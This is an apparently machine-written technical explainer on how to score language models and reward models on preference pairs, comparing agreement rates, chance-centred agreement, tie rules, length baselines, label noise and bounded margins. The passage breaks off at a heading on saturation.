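# Agreement rates and continuous margins for scoring how language models rank preferred responses

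## How a preference pair becomes a score

Preference-pair scoring tests language models, and the reward models that help train them, on existing text. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a reference (human annotators, a set of rules, or a stronger model) has marked as better. The model under test assigns a number to each response, and it agrees with the reference if the better response gets the higher number. The tester can then count the agreements over a few thousand pairs, or average the gaps between the two numbers in each pair.

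Much of this work concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model grades a language model's responses, and the language model learns from the grades. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, released what they call the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models. Newer benchmarks such as *RewardBench 2* (2025) and *RMGAP* (2026) still report accuracy. However, RewardBench 2 compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ran the test directly on chat models, without a reward model. Grammar researchers also use this test. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality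 in Language Models*, work partly with minimal pairs (a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that are otherwise nearly the same) and check which sentence the model gives a higher probability.

### Pairs and the population behind them

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In RewardBench's coding subsets, y⁺ is a correct program and y⁻ is a version with a bug. In some of its safety subsets, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is dangerous or offensive text. Another safety subset contains harmless prompts with alarming words, and y⁺ is the response that answers the prompt.

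Labels that mark a clear error, such as a bug in code, are more reliable than labels that record only which of two responses a human rater liked better. Many older datasets have only the second kind, and raters disagree. For that reason, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for some of these datasets at 60 to 70%. Where several people rate a pair, Chen and colleagues take the majority's choice as the preferred response. They add that most datasets either have a single rater or publish only the aggregate, so a pair that split the raters almost evenly can look the same as a unanimous one.

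Any finite set of pairs is a sample from the population of prompts and responses about which the tester wants to make a claim. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researcher Mujing Li, is mainly about this distinction between sample and population. Li calls the population the reference pair distribution. The true share of its pairs that a model ranks correctly is fixed but unknown, and the share on a benchmark of K pairs is an estimate of it. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small or because it comes from the wrong population, and collecting more pairs of the same sort reduces only the first kind of error.

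The weighting of pairs changes the population that a score describes. RewardBench's reasoning section has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 coding pairs, and Lambert and colleagues increase the weight of the mathematics pairs so that the two skills count equally. A model that ranks 90% of the coding pairs and 60% of the mathematics pairs correctly would score about 81% if all 1,431 pairs were pooled and 75% with the equal weighting. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixtures of tasks, so a reader who wants to know about "reasoning" has to decide which mixture is closer to what they mean.

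### The scores in use

A score S(x, y) is any single number that a model, or a procedure built on a model, attaches to a response given its prompt. Subtracting one score from the other gives the signed margin:

d = S(x, y⁺) − S(x, y⁻)

A positive margin means the model agrees with the reference on that pair, and a negative margin means it ranks the two responses in the opposite order. The definition does not specify where S comes from, and that choice matters a great deal in practice.

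The most direct way to score a response with a language model is to use its summed log-likelihood. The model gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Every token with a probability below 1 adds a negative number to that sum, so long responses tend to score low just because of their length. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the token-normalised log-likelihood.

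Summed and per-token log-likelihood can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose a rejected response has ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the preferred response has twenty, each with probability 0.6. The sums are −6.9 and −10.2, so the rejected response scores higher. Per token, the scores are −0.69 and −0.51, so the preferred response scores higher. Something like this happens with real models, since annotators tend to prefer longer responses. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference data, Chen and colleagues found that the chat model Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by summed log-likelihood and 54% by the token-normalised version. Three other tuned models of that generation went from 40–42% to 53–54%. Changing the score alone moved all four models from below chance to slightly above it. Chen and colleagues are wary of the normalised figure, though,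 because nobody samples text from a length-normalised distribution and it is unclear how one would.

A separate reward model avoids likelihood altogether. Its developers usually take a language model, add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into one number r, and train the whole on preference pairs. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

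P(y⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A margin of 0 then corresponds to an even chance, a margin of 1 to about 73%, and a margin of 3 to about 95%. The size of the margin therefore has a meaning that a difference in likelihood lacks, to the extent that the trained model's probabilities are accurate. The absolute level of the reward still means nothing, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no margin.

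Finally there is the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model. The score here is the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of DPO training, times a constant β. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair.) If π is the tuned model and π₀ the starting model, the margin comes to

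d = β × {[log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)] − [log π₀(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁻)]}

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. In words, the margin is β times the change in the summed log-likelihood gap between the two responses. It can therefore be positive while the tuned model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. If the starting model's gap was −5, the tuned model's gap is −3 and β is 0.1, the implicit reward margin is +0.2, and a benchmark that uses it records a correct ranking. A benchmark that uses the tuned model's own likelihood records an error on the same pair. Chen and colleagues regard the likelihood version as the more important in practice, since users receive text sampled from the tuned model and not from its ratio to an earlier one. That seems right for questions about what a chat model will write, and less relevant when somebody uses the DPO model only as a grader.

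Explicit and implicit rewards also differ in quality. On *RMGAP*, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters ranks 55.4% of pairs correctly, while a dedicated reward model of the same size built on Qwen3 ranks 70.0% correctly, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. In a controlled comparison, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from the same language models on the same data and found that the implicit reward relied more on the particular tokens in a response. It was usually less accurate than the explicit reward when they paraphrased or translated the responses, but as accurate or more accurate when they switched to mathematics and code.

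### Likelihood is not preference

Pretraining fits a language model to text as people write it, so the likelihood it assigns to a response mostly tracks how typical the text is. A response can be likely because it is common, conventionally formatted or stylistically ordinary, and none of these makes it correct or safe. Li therefore warns against saying that a model "prefers" the response to which it gives the higher likelihood.

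"The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key", but people often make this mistake. As Wang and colleagues argue, the sentence is almost certainly more likely in ordinary use than a long, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole, so a model of ordinary use need not rank the grammatical one higher. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem by keeping the words and meaning nearly constant, so that the two sentences differ mainly in grammar. Likelihood separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well in such pairs, but much less sharply when the sentences are unrelated.

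The two answers in a chat benchmark pair rarely differ in only one way. They can differ in length, tone and layout as well as quality, and any of these can change the likelihood the model assigns to them. Agreement with the reference on such pairs is still informative, but it is evidence of how the model orders texts and only indirect evidence of anything we might call its values.

A correct ranking does not imply that the model would write the preferred response. Razin and colleagues trained models to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles (closed routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once) from other sequences of points. The models' implicit rewards ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the models did not generate a single valid cycle. DPO training can even widen the margin while making the preferred response less likely because, as Lambert describes, it often lowers the probability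 of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one faster.

### Two summaries of one list

Whatever the score, running a model over K pairs produces a list of K signed margins. The agreement rate A is the share of them that are positive:

A = (number of pairs with d > 0) / K

Most papers call it accuracy, pairwise accuracy or ranking accuracy. The mean margin is the ordinary average of the same list:

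mean margin = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

The agreement rate estimates the probability that a randomly drawn pair has a positive margin, and the average margin estimates the expected margin across all pairs. Li presents both as measurements of a fixed model and tries them on eight Qwen2.5 models. Li writes that the preprint "does not introduce a new benchmark" and grants that comparing responses in pairs is old, but offers a cleaner account of what such a comparison estimates. The work has a single author and tests one model family on one dataset, so the definitions deserve more confidence than any general lesson from the numbers.

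Papers differ in how they score ties, where both responses get the same score. Li uses a strict inequality, so a tie counts as disagreement. Chen and colleagues count it as agreement, and Razin and colleagues give it half a point. A broken model that assigned every response the same score would therefore get 0%, 100% or 50%, respectively. This hardly matters for working models (where Li reports ties, they make up at most 1% of pairs), but the convention is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

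The agreement rate depends only on the order of the scores, so a transformation that preserves the order can change the mean margin but not the agreement rate. *RMGAP*, for instance, computes the implicit reward without the factor β. If β is 0.1, omitting it makes every margin ten times larger without changing any ranking. An order-preserving transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can even change the sign of the mean margin.

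Unlike the agreement rate, the mean margin reflects how strongly a model favors one response over the other. If the score is a summed log-likelihood, a margin of log 2, or about 0.69, means the model gives the preferred response twice the probability of the rejected one, and a margin of 6.9 means about a thousand times the probability. The agreement rate counts each as one correct pair.

Because of this difference the two summaries can contradict each other outright. Suppose five pairs have the margins

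+0.4, +0.3, +0.1, −0.1, −2.0

Three of the five are positive, so the agreement rate is 0.6, above the 0.5 that guessing would give on average. The margins add up to −1.3, so the mean margin is −0.26, below zero. By one measure the model leans towards the reference and by the other it leans away. (Five pairs are of course far too few to support either claim: a coin gets three or more right half the time.)

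The fifth pair alone causes the conflict. Without it, the agreement rate would be 0.75 and the mean margin +0.175, so both measures would support the same conclusion. With it, the mean stays above zero only if the fifth margin is smaller than 0.7 in size, whereas the agreement rate is 0.6 whether that margin is −0.01 or −200.

Whether the fifth pair should have so much influence depends on why its margin is so large. If the scores are token-normalised log-likelihoods, −2.0 means that the typical token of the preferred response is about a seventh as probable as that of the rejected one. Li lists rare tokens, odd formatting and differences in length among the causes of such gaps. If one of these is the cause, the mean margin mostly reflects that incidental feature, so testers often clip or squash margins before averaging them. But the model may also have ranked a badly wrong answer far above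 a good one. In that case, −2.0 is the most useful number in the list, and the agreement rate discards its size. The tester has to read the pair to find out which explanation is right.

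## How agreement rates are centred on chance

Random scoring gives an agreement rate of about 0.5, so the informative part of the number is its distance from 0.5. Centring moves that point to zero. Give each pair +1 if the model agrees with the reference and −1 if it disagrees, then take the average. A share A of the pairs contributes +1 and a share 1 − A contributes −1, so

m = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

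In an example from Li, a model ranks 720 of 1,000 pairs correctly, so A is 0.72 and m is (720 − 280) / 1,000 = 0.44. Here m is the surplus of agreements over disagreements as a share of all pairs, not an accuracy of 44%. A model that was certain to rank 44% of pairs correctly and guessed at random on the other 56% would get the same result on average, since half the guesses would be right and 0.44 + 0.28 = 0.72. Real models don't divide pairs so neatly, but this split gives a sense of the size of m.

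Centring doubles both the distance from chance and the standard error. For 1,000 independent pairs, A is 0.22 above chance, with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or 0.0142. m is 0.44 above chance, with a standard error of 0.0284. Both are 15.5 standard errors from chance. The doubling also cancels out when two models are compared, so centring doesn't change whether a difference between them is significant.

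Centring agreement rates on chance changes how a result reads. Among Li's eight Qwen2.5 models, the lowest agreement rate is 0.615 and the highest is 0.771. In terms of m, the same two models score 0.23 and 0.54. A writer could therefore describe the second model as about 25% better using A, or 136% better using m. Differences in points are safer than ratios, as long as the writer says whether they are points of A or of m.

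### Kendall's tau and the rank-biserial correlation

Kendall's tau, which predates language models, is a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. It is the number of item pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, tau equals 2A − 1, where A is the fraction of pairs in the same order.

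The results in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) illustrate this identity. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and checked whether a language model's token-normalised log-likelihoods put them in the same order. Five responses make ten pairs. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B ranked 67.94% of the pairs correctly and had an average tau of 0.3588, which is 2 × 0.6794 − 1. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had 48.56% and −0.0287, which also fits, apart from rounding. A table with both pair accuracy and tau therefore reports the same result twice. Spearman's correlation, the paper's main ranking measure, adds information because it also depends on how far each response is from its place in the reward model's ranking.

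The rank-biserial correlation compares every member of one group with every member of another and subtracts the share of comparisons lost from the share won. For preference data, it would compare every preferred response with every rejected response, including responses to other prompts. Centred agreement compares only responses to the same prompt, which matters because scores for different prompts are often not comparable. A reward model might score every answer to an easy question above every answer to a hard one and still rank the answers to each question perfectly.

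A matched-pairs version of the rank-biserial correlation compares responses only within prompts and also takes some account of the size of the margins. It ranks the margins by absolute size and weights each pair by its rank. In the earlier example, the margins were +0.4, +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −2.0. The positive margins have ranks 4, 3 and 1.5, and the negative ones have ranks 1.5 and 5, so the correlation is (8.5 − 6.5) / 15 = 0.13. Centred agreement is 0.2 and the mean margin is −0.26. The fifth pair counts for more in this correlation than in m, but the correlation would be the same if that pair's margin were −200.

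### Tasks with other chance levels

If a task has a chance level c, the general correction for a raw accuracy a is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

The numerator is the distance above chance and the denominator is the largest distance possible. With c = 1/2, the formula reduces to 2a − 1. A raw accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 on pairs, but 0.60 on a benchmark such as *RewardBench 2*, where chance is 25%. The standard error grows by the same factor as the distance from chance, so here too the correction doesn't change statistical significance. Negative values are harder to compare across formats, because a model that is wrong on every item gets −1 with two options but only −1/3 with four.

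Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) needed this correction in *Anosognosia in LLMs* because they used several task formats. They studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and trained models to recognise text from 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of themselves. The model either named the precision used to generate a single text, or picked the text generated at a given precision from two or three options. The table below gives their approximate raw accuracies for Qwen3-32B after training, and its last column applies the formula to them.

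| Task | Chance | Raw accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from two texts | 50% | 61% | 0.22 |
| Pick from three texts | 33% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Name the precision of one text | 33% | 38% | 0.07 |

Picking from two texts and picking from three look equally successful before correction, but afterwards the three-way result is almost twice as far above chance. Izawa and colleagues average the three corrected values into one score, which would be about 0.23 here. The raw accuracies would average 53%, but it would be hard to say what to compare that with.

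The correction gives formats the same zero and maximum but doesn't make them equally difficult. In the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B also picked the best of the five responses 29.27% of the time, against 20% by chance. That comes to 0.12 after correction, compared with 0.36 for the pairwise rate, although both figures come from the same model, responses and likelihoods. Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.40 in the table could likewise come from the format.

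A very low agreement rate can still be close to chance. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, Chen and colleagues counted a model as correct only if it put all four in the right order. With length normalisation, the best of the 14 models in their tables was correct 3.5% of the time. That is slightly below the 4.2% expected from random ordering, since four responses can be ordered in 24 ways.

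### What to do with ties

Let p, t and n be the shares of positive, tied and negative margins, which add up to 1. The three tie rules described earlier then lead to different versions of m:

| Rule | Used by | m | m if every pair ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inequality | Li | p − n − t | −1 |
| Half credit | Razin and colleagues | p − n | 0 |
| Tie counts as success | Chen and colleagues | p − n + t | +1 |

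The last column shows why half credit fits a centred measure best. A scorer that ties every pair has no information about the responses, so it should score zero. The strict rule gives it −1, the same as a scorer that ranks every pair backwards. The two are very different in practice, because reversing the sign of every score would make the backwards scorer perfect but leave the constant scorer's pairs tied.

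The effect is small with log-likelihoods. The tie rates Li gives are for a supplementary run with Qwen's chat format and range from 0.33% to 1.00%, so the strict rule lowers m by 0.0033 to 0.0100 compared with half credit (and A by half as much). This penalty is smaller than the sampling noise, since the standard error of m with 5,120 pairs is about 0.013 for a model with 70% agreement. The penalty varies between models, though, which could matter in a very close comparison.

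Reward models can produce ties even though their scores have decimals. When Haldar and colleagues scored five responses to each of 3,854 prompts with a Skywork reward model, 444 prompts (11.52%) had at least one exact tie. Each prompt has ten pairs, so at least 1.15% of all pairs tied. They attribute the ties to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rewards of 17.60 and 17.65 both become 17.625. They discarded the tied prompts and any others where neighbouring responses scored less than 0.5 apart. A judge that grades on a scale of 1 to 10 gives much coarser scores. If it ties 20% of pairs, the strict rule and the generous one give values of m that differ by 0.4.

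### When 50% is the wrong zero

Ties in the reference also affect the chance level. Chen and colleagues report 54% agreement for Zephyr-7B-DPO on AlpacaFarm with token-normalised scores, leaving out pairs that split the raters evenly. When they include those pairs and credit the model on them only if its two likelihoods are nearly equal, the figure drops to 42%. Random scores would rarely be that close, so chance is below 50% when ties are included, and 2A − 1 would make the model look worse than it is.

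Length is a more common problem, because summed log-likelihoods favour short responses regardless of quality. Suppose the raters preferred the longer response in 60% of pairs. A scorer that always favours the shorter one would agree with them 40% of the time, and its m would be −0.2, even though its choices don't depend on quality.

Summed scores give similar results for the four tuned models in the AlpacaFarm comparison, which date from 2023 and early 2024. Their agreement rates of 40–42% are −0.20 to −0.16 when centred, compared with +0.06 to +0.08 with length normalisation. Depending on the scoring method, someone could report from the same models and pairs that tuned chat models lean against human preferences or slightly towards them.

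The full results from Chen and colleagues make the length explanation more plausible. On the test set of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments, the summed scores of all 14 models agree with the reference on between 23.1% and 24.8% of pairs. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gets 23.9%, and the far more capable Gemma-7B gets 24.2%. On the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness data, the range is 45.5% to 46.7%. Such different models are unlikely to disagree with Reddit users to the same degree because of what they learned about good answers, whereas a shared preference for short responses would easily explain it. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues do not report the agreement rate for length alone.

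Length doesn't always dominate. On a synthetic dataset in the same study, agreement rates from summed scores depend on the model, ranging from 65.9% for GPT-2 to 79.6% for Zephyr-7B-DPO. Dividing by length doesn't fully solve the problem. On the synthetic data, it raises 13 of the 14 models to between 81.5% and 95.1%, but lowers Gemma-7B-IT from 76.5% to 56.6%. On the Reddit test set, all 14 models remain below 50% after normalisation, at 40.6% to 45.3%.

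A length-only scorer is therefore a useful second baseline next to the 50% of random scoring, and it requires only a count of tokens. For summed log-likelihoods, the relevant version picks the shorter response. A model with 42% agreement is above this baseline if the scorer gets 40%, but below it if the scorer gets 48%. For reward models, which may have learned that raters like long answers, the relevant version picks the longer response. If it gets 60%, a reward model with 62% agreement is only two points better than counting tokens. Raters may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, such as completeness, so matching the baseline doesn't prove that a model ignores quality. But when a model only matches the baseline, its agreement rate alone can't show that it responds to anything besides length.

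The tester can also split the pairs by whether the preferred response is the longer one. Suppose it is longer in 60% of pairs, and a model ranks 20% of those correctly and 90% of the rest. Its overall agreement rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, slightly below chance. The shorter-is-better scorer would get 0% and 100% on the two groups. With the groups weighted equally, that scorer averages 50% and the model averages 55%, so the model's rankings carry some information beyond length that the overall rate doesn't show.

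Izawa and colleagues also compare summed log-likelihoods, but they avoid the problem by formatting their candidates, which are short labels such as "16-bit", to have the same number of tokens. This is rarely possible with chat responses.

### Wrong labels and the attainable ceiling

Li lists noisy labels among the limits of the measure without working out their effect. The simplest case is a reference that has the two responses the wrong way round in a random share e of the pairs. Let A* be the agreement rate the model would have with correct labels. The model then agrees with the recorded label in two ways: it ranks a correctly labelled pair correctly, or it ranks a mislabelled pair incorrectly. Hence

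A = (1 − e)A* + e(1 − A*)

Substituting this into 2A − 1 and collecting terms gives

m = (1 − 2e)(2A* − 1) = (1 − 2e)m*

where m* is the centred agreement with correct labels. The mean margin shrinks by the same factor. Swapping the labels turns a margin of d into −d, so if the mean with correct labels is μ, the expected mean with errors is (1 − e)μ − eμ = (1 − 2e)μ. With 10% of labels wrong, both measures lose a fifth of their value. A model with a true agreement rate of 0.72 would show m = 0.352 in place of 0.44, and A = 0.676.

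Random mislabelling leaves a centred agreement rate of zero unchanged, and it doesn't change the sign of other rates as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. It can therefore hide a real preference, but it can't explain why agreement rates for summed likelihoods fall well below 50% on large datasets. Rates that low must have a systematic cause, such as response length.

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, even a perfect model can reach only A = 1 − e and m = 1 − 2e. Lambert and colleagues give a ceiling of 60 to 70% for some older preference datasets, which on this simple account would correspond to wrong labels in 30 to 40% of pairs. Suppose a reward model scores 62% on a dataset with a ceiling of 65%. Its m is 0.24 out of a possible 0.30, or 80% of the maximum, which implies that it would agree with correct labels about 90% of the time. If the ceiling is instead 70%, the implied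 agreement with correct labels falls to 80%. The result of dividing by 1 − 2e is only as accurate as the estimate of e, and the division enlarges the standard error along with the score.

Repeated ratings offer one way to estimate e. If two raters each make independent errors at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and their centred agreement is (1 − 2e)². Raters who agree on 70% of pairs have a centred agreement of 0.4. Taking the square root gives 1 − 2e ≈ 0.63, so e is about 0.18, and the ceiling for a model tested against one rater's labels is about 82%. These estimates assume that each pair has a right answer which raters sometimes miss. Where raters simply have different tastes, a minority label is not an error, but the labels still limit how high any single scorer's agreement rate can be.

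Labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. People presumably make more of them on close calls, and if the model's margins on those pairs are also small, the two measures no longer shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a model ranks 100 pairs perfectly, half with a margin of 0.1 and half with a margin of 1.0, so that m is 1 and the mean margin is 0.55. If 20 labels are wrong at random, m falls to 0.6 and the mean margin to about 0.33, a loss of 40% each. If all 20 errors are among the pairs with small margins, m still falls to 0.6, but the mean margin only drops to 0.51, a loss of 7%. Errors on pairs with large margins reduce the mean margin more than m.

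## How continuous margins are bounded

Testers can bound each margin before averaging, which limits the influence of any single pair but keeps some information about strength. Different bounding methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same list of margins.

### Where very large margins come from

With log-likelihood scores, the margin is the logarithm of a ratio:

d = log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = log [π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)]

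Margins of log 2 (twice as probable) and −log 2 (half as probable) average to 0, whereas the plain ratios 2 and 1/2 average to 1.25.

If the scores are token-normalised, the size of the margin also depends on how a model's tokeniser splits text. Suppose two models agree on the probability of every response, but one splits each response into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The second model's per-token scores and mean margin are then 25% larger in magnitude. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing by the number of bytes instead, which removes this dependence. It also describes subtracting the answer's log-likelihood without the question, so that the score measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Each of these scores has its own scale, so a mean margin of 0.3 on one can't be compared with 0.3 on another.

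Rare tokens are a bigger problem, because a logarithm has no lower limit. A response of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.6, scores −0.51 per token. If one of those tokens, such as an unusual name, has a probability of one in a million, the score drops to −1.18. That token moves the margin by 0.67, more than the largest positive margin in the earlier five-pair example.

Layout can have a similar effect. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen3 model to score reasoning text from four larger models. They found that the first token of each reasoning step tends to have a low probability, because the reasoning could go in many directions there. In one eight-token step, the first token has a log-probability of −6.69, accounts for 39% of the total and helps pull the average down to −2.15. A 67-token step that opens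 with the same two words averages −0.41. An argument written in short steps therefore scores lower than one written in long steps. When the researchers left out the first tokens and selected training data with the corrected score, the resulting models were about 6% more accurate on average than with the best existing selection method. This suggests that the penalty on short steps had little to do with quality.

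Some researchers report margins without bounding them. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a modified Qwen3 model with the original on eight scientific tasks. Their margin is the logit of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, where a logit is the raw number a model gives a token before converting it to a probability. The modified model had a higher mean margin on all eight tasks, but at the smaller of two model sizes, the two models' distributions overlapped substantially on most tasks. Fan and colleagues show this overlap by plotting the distributions, which Li lists as one alternative to clipping.

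### Clipping

Clipping replaces any margin beyond a chosen limit c with the limit itself:

clipped margin = max(−c, min(c, d))

In the five-pair example, the margins were +0.4, +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −2.0. Clipping at ±0.5 changes only the last margin, to −0.5, and raises the mean from −0.26 to +0.04. Clipping at ±1 gives a mean of −0.06. The mean changes sign when the clipping limit c is 0.7, and we can't tell from the margins alone whether c should be above or below that value. Dividing the clipped margins by c scales them to between −1 and 1 without changing the sign of the mean.

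Clipping margins symmetrically never changes which ones are positive, so the agreement rate stays at 0.6. Clipping only one side would be unfair, because a floor without a ceiling shrinks a model's worst errors but leaves its largest successes unchanged.

Taking the median avoids having to choose c, and for the five margins it gives +0.1. But the median is positive whenever more than half of the margins are positive, so using its sign to judge the model adds nothing to the agreement rate.

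Researchers often clip the scores instead of the margins. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) clipped the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods so that extreme values would not dominate comparisons between models. *Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (2025) added 120 models to an existing set of 898 and clipped the new models at −1495.9, the threshold computed from the existing set. Recomputing the percentile for each model would have given each its own scale. If both responses in a pair fall below the threshold, however, clipping gives them the same score and the margin becomes 0.

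The floor can also apply to single tokens. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) uses a floor of −2 on each token's log-likelihood, which treats every token with a probability below 13.5% as if it had that probability. In the twenty-token example, this raises the score from −1.18 to −0.59, close to the −0.51 that the response would get without the rare token. If the rejected response scores −0.8 and has no tokens below the floor, the preferred response now wins a comparison it lost before. So a floor on tokens, unlike a limit on margins, can change the agreement rate. This is an improvement if the improbable token is an unusual name, which is noise for most purposes, but if it is a wrong digit in the final answer, the floor hides the error the tester wanted to find.

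The benchmark's developers repeated their comparison with a floor of −3 and with two smooth transformations, a square root and a logarithm, that shrink large losses without a hard limit. The values changed, but GPT-5.5 with any amount of reasoning still ranked above Claude Opus 4.7, which still ranked above GPT-5.4 nano. This is good evidence for that ranking, but the order of models that are closer together may depend on how the margins are bounded, as the change of sign at c = 0.7 shows.

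### Differences between probabilities

A difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so it needs no added bound. But it is nearly useless for whole responses, because their probabilities are tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Nearly every difference between long responses would round to zero, and the few short responses would determine the mean.

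A per-token probability avoids this. *LUMOS* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours an answer by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is the exponential of its token-normalised log-likelihood. LUMOS averages this value over correct answers, but a tester with preference pairs can subtract the value for y⁻ from that for y⁺. For the earlier pair with token probabilities of 0.6 (preferred) and 0.5 (rejected), the difference is +0.1. Taking exponentials preserves order, so the agreement rate is the same as for token-normalised log-likelihoods.

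Per-token probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 differ by 0.05, while 0.80 and 0.40 differ by 0.40, but the log-likelihood margin is log 2 in both cases. Using probability differences therefore gives more weight to pairs whose text is more predictable to the model, which may be unrelated to how clearly one response is better.

In activation patching, researchers copy internal values from one run of a language model into another and measure how the output changes. The size of the measured effect can depend on whether they use probabilities or logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. If all other logits stay the same, a token at 0.2% rises to about 1.5%, and a token at 50% rises to 88%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards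 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured both probability and logit difference in one experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their ratio for how much one prompt position stands out was 4.33 by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Their main reason is that a transformer's components contribute additively to the logits, so one component's contribution to a logit difference depends little on what the others do. This is a good reason when tracing a circuit, but it matters less when comparing finished responses. They say that accuracy is, in a sense, what we care about in the end, and that it can suit experiments that test a finished hypothesis. They also warn that a logit difference can grow just because the wrong answer became less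 likely. Margins often grow this way in DPO training.

### The logistic margin

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Stretching it to run from −1 to 1 gives the logistic margin:

b = 2σ(d/τ) − 1, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Putting the two terms over a common denominator shows that this is a hyperbolic tangent:

b = (1 − e^(−d/τ)) / (1 + e^(−d/τ)) = tanh(d/2τ)

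The constant τ, often called a temperature, has the same units as d and sets how large a margin must be to count as large. A margin of τ becomes 0.46, and a margin of 5τ becomes 0.99.

The logistic margin b can be read as the expected score on a pair for a judge who picks the preferred response with probability σ(d/τ), where each pick scores +1 or −1 as in centred agreement. The mean logistic margin is thus the centred agreement that such a judge would get on average. For reward models trained on the Bradley–Terry model, τ = 1 is the natural choice because σ(d) is the model's predicted probability that y⁺ wins. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) interprets the implicit reward of DPO in the same way.

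For summed log-likelihoods with τ = 1, the formula becomes

b = [π(y⁺) − π(y⁻)] / [π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)]

A margin can be bounded by rescaling the two responses' probabilities to add up to 1 and taking the difference. The result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it works even when both are tiny. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studies a model that has to answer "2" or "3", and reports both the raw logit gap and the probability of "2" among those two options alone.

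The agreement count and the raw margin are the two ends of this family. As τ falls towards 0, e^(−d/τ) vanishes for positive d and grows without limit for negative d, so b tends to +1 or −1 respectively. At d = 0, b is 0 for every τ, which matches the derivation in *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), where σ tends to a step function with the value 0.5 at zero. The mean of b therefore tends to centred agreement with half credit for ties. As τ grows, b approaches d/(2τ), because tanh(u) is almost equal to u when u is small, and the mean of b multiplied by 2τ approaches the ordinary mean margin.

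The five margins give these results:

| τ | Mean logistic margin | Multiplied by 2τ |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as τ → 0 | +0.20 | n/a |
| 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 0.3 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −0.013 | −0.259 |

The first row is the centred agreement of these pairs, and the last is already very close to their raw mean of −0.26. The sign changes at a τ of about 0.32, so a tester would report that the model leans towards the reference at τ = 0.1 and away from it at τ = 1. Token-normalised scores have no natural value of τ, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results or show the results for several values.

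According to *Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers* (2018), Yan and colleagues used the logistic form in 2003 in place of a count of correctly ordered pairs. The count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and the smooth logistic curve provides one. *Smooth-AP* (2020) makes the same substitution for image search. A small τ stays close to the count, while a large τ gives a useful slope over a wider range of margins but approximates the count less closely. Testing a finished model requires no slope, so this reason for choosing a larger τ doesn't apply.

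### Saturation

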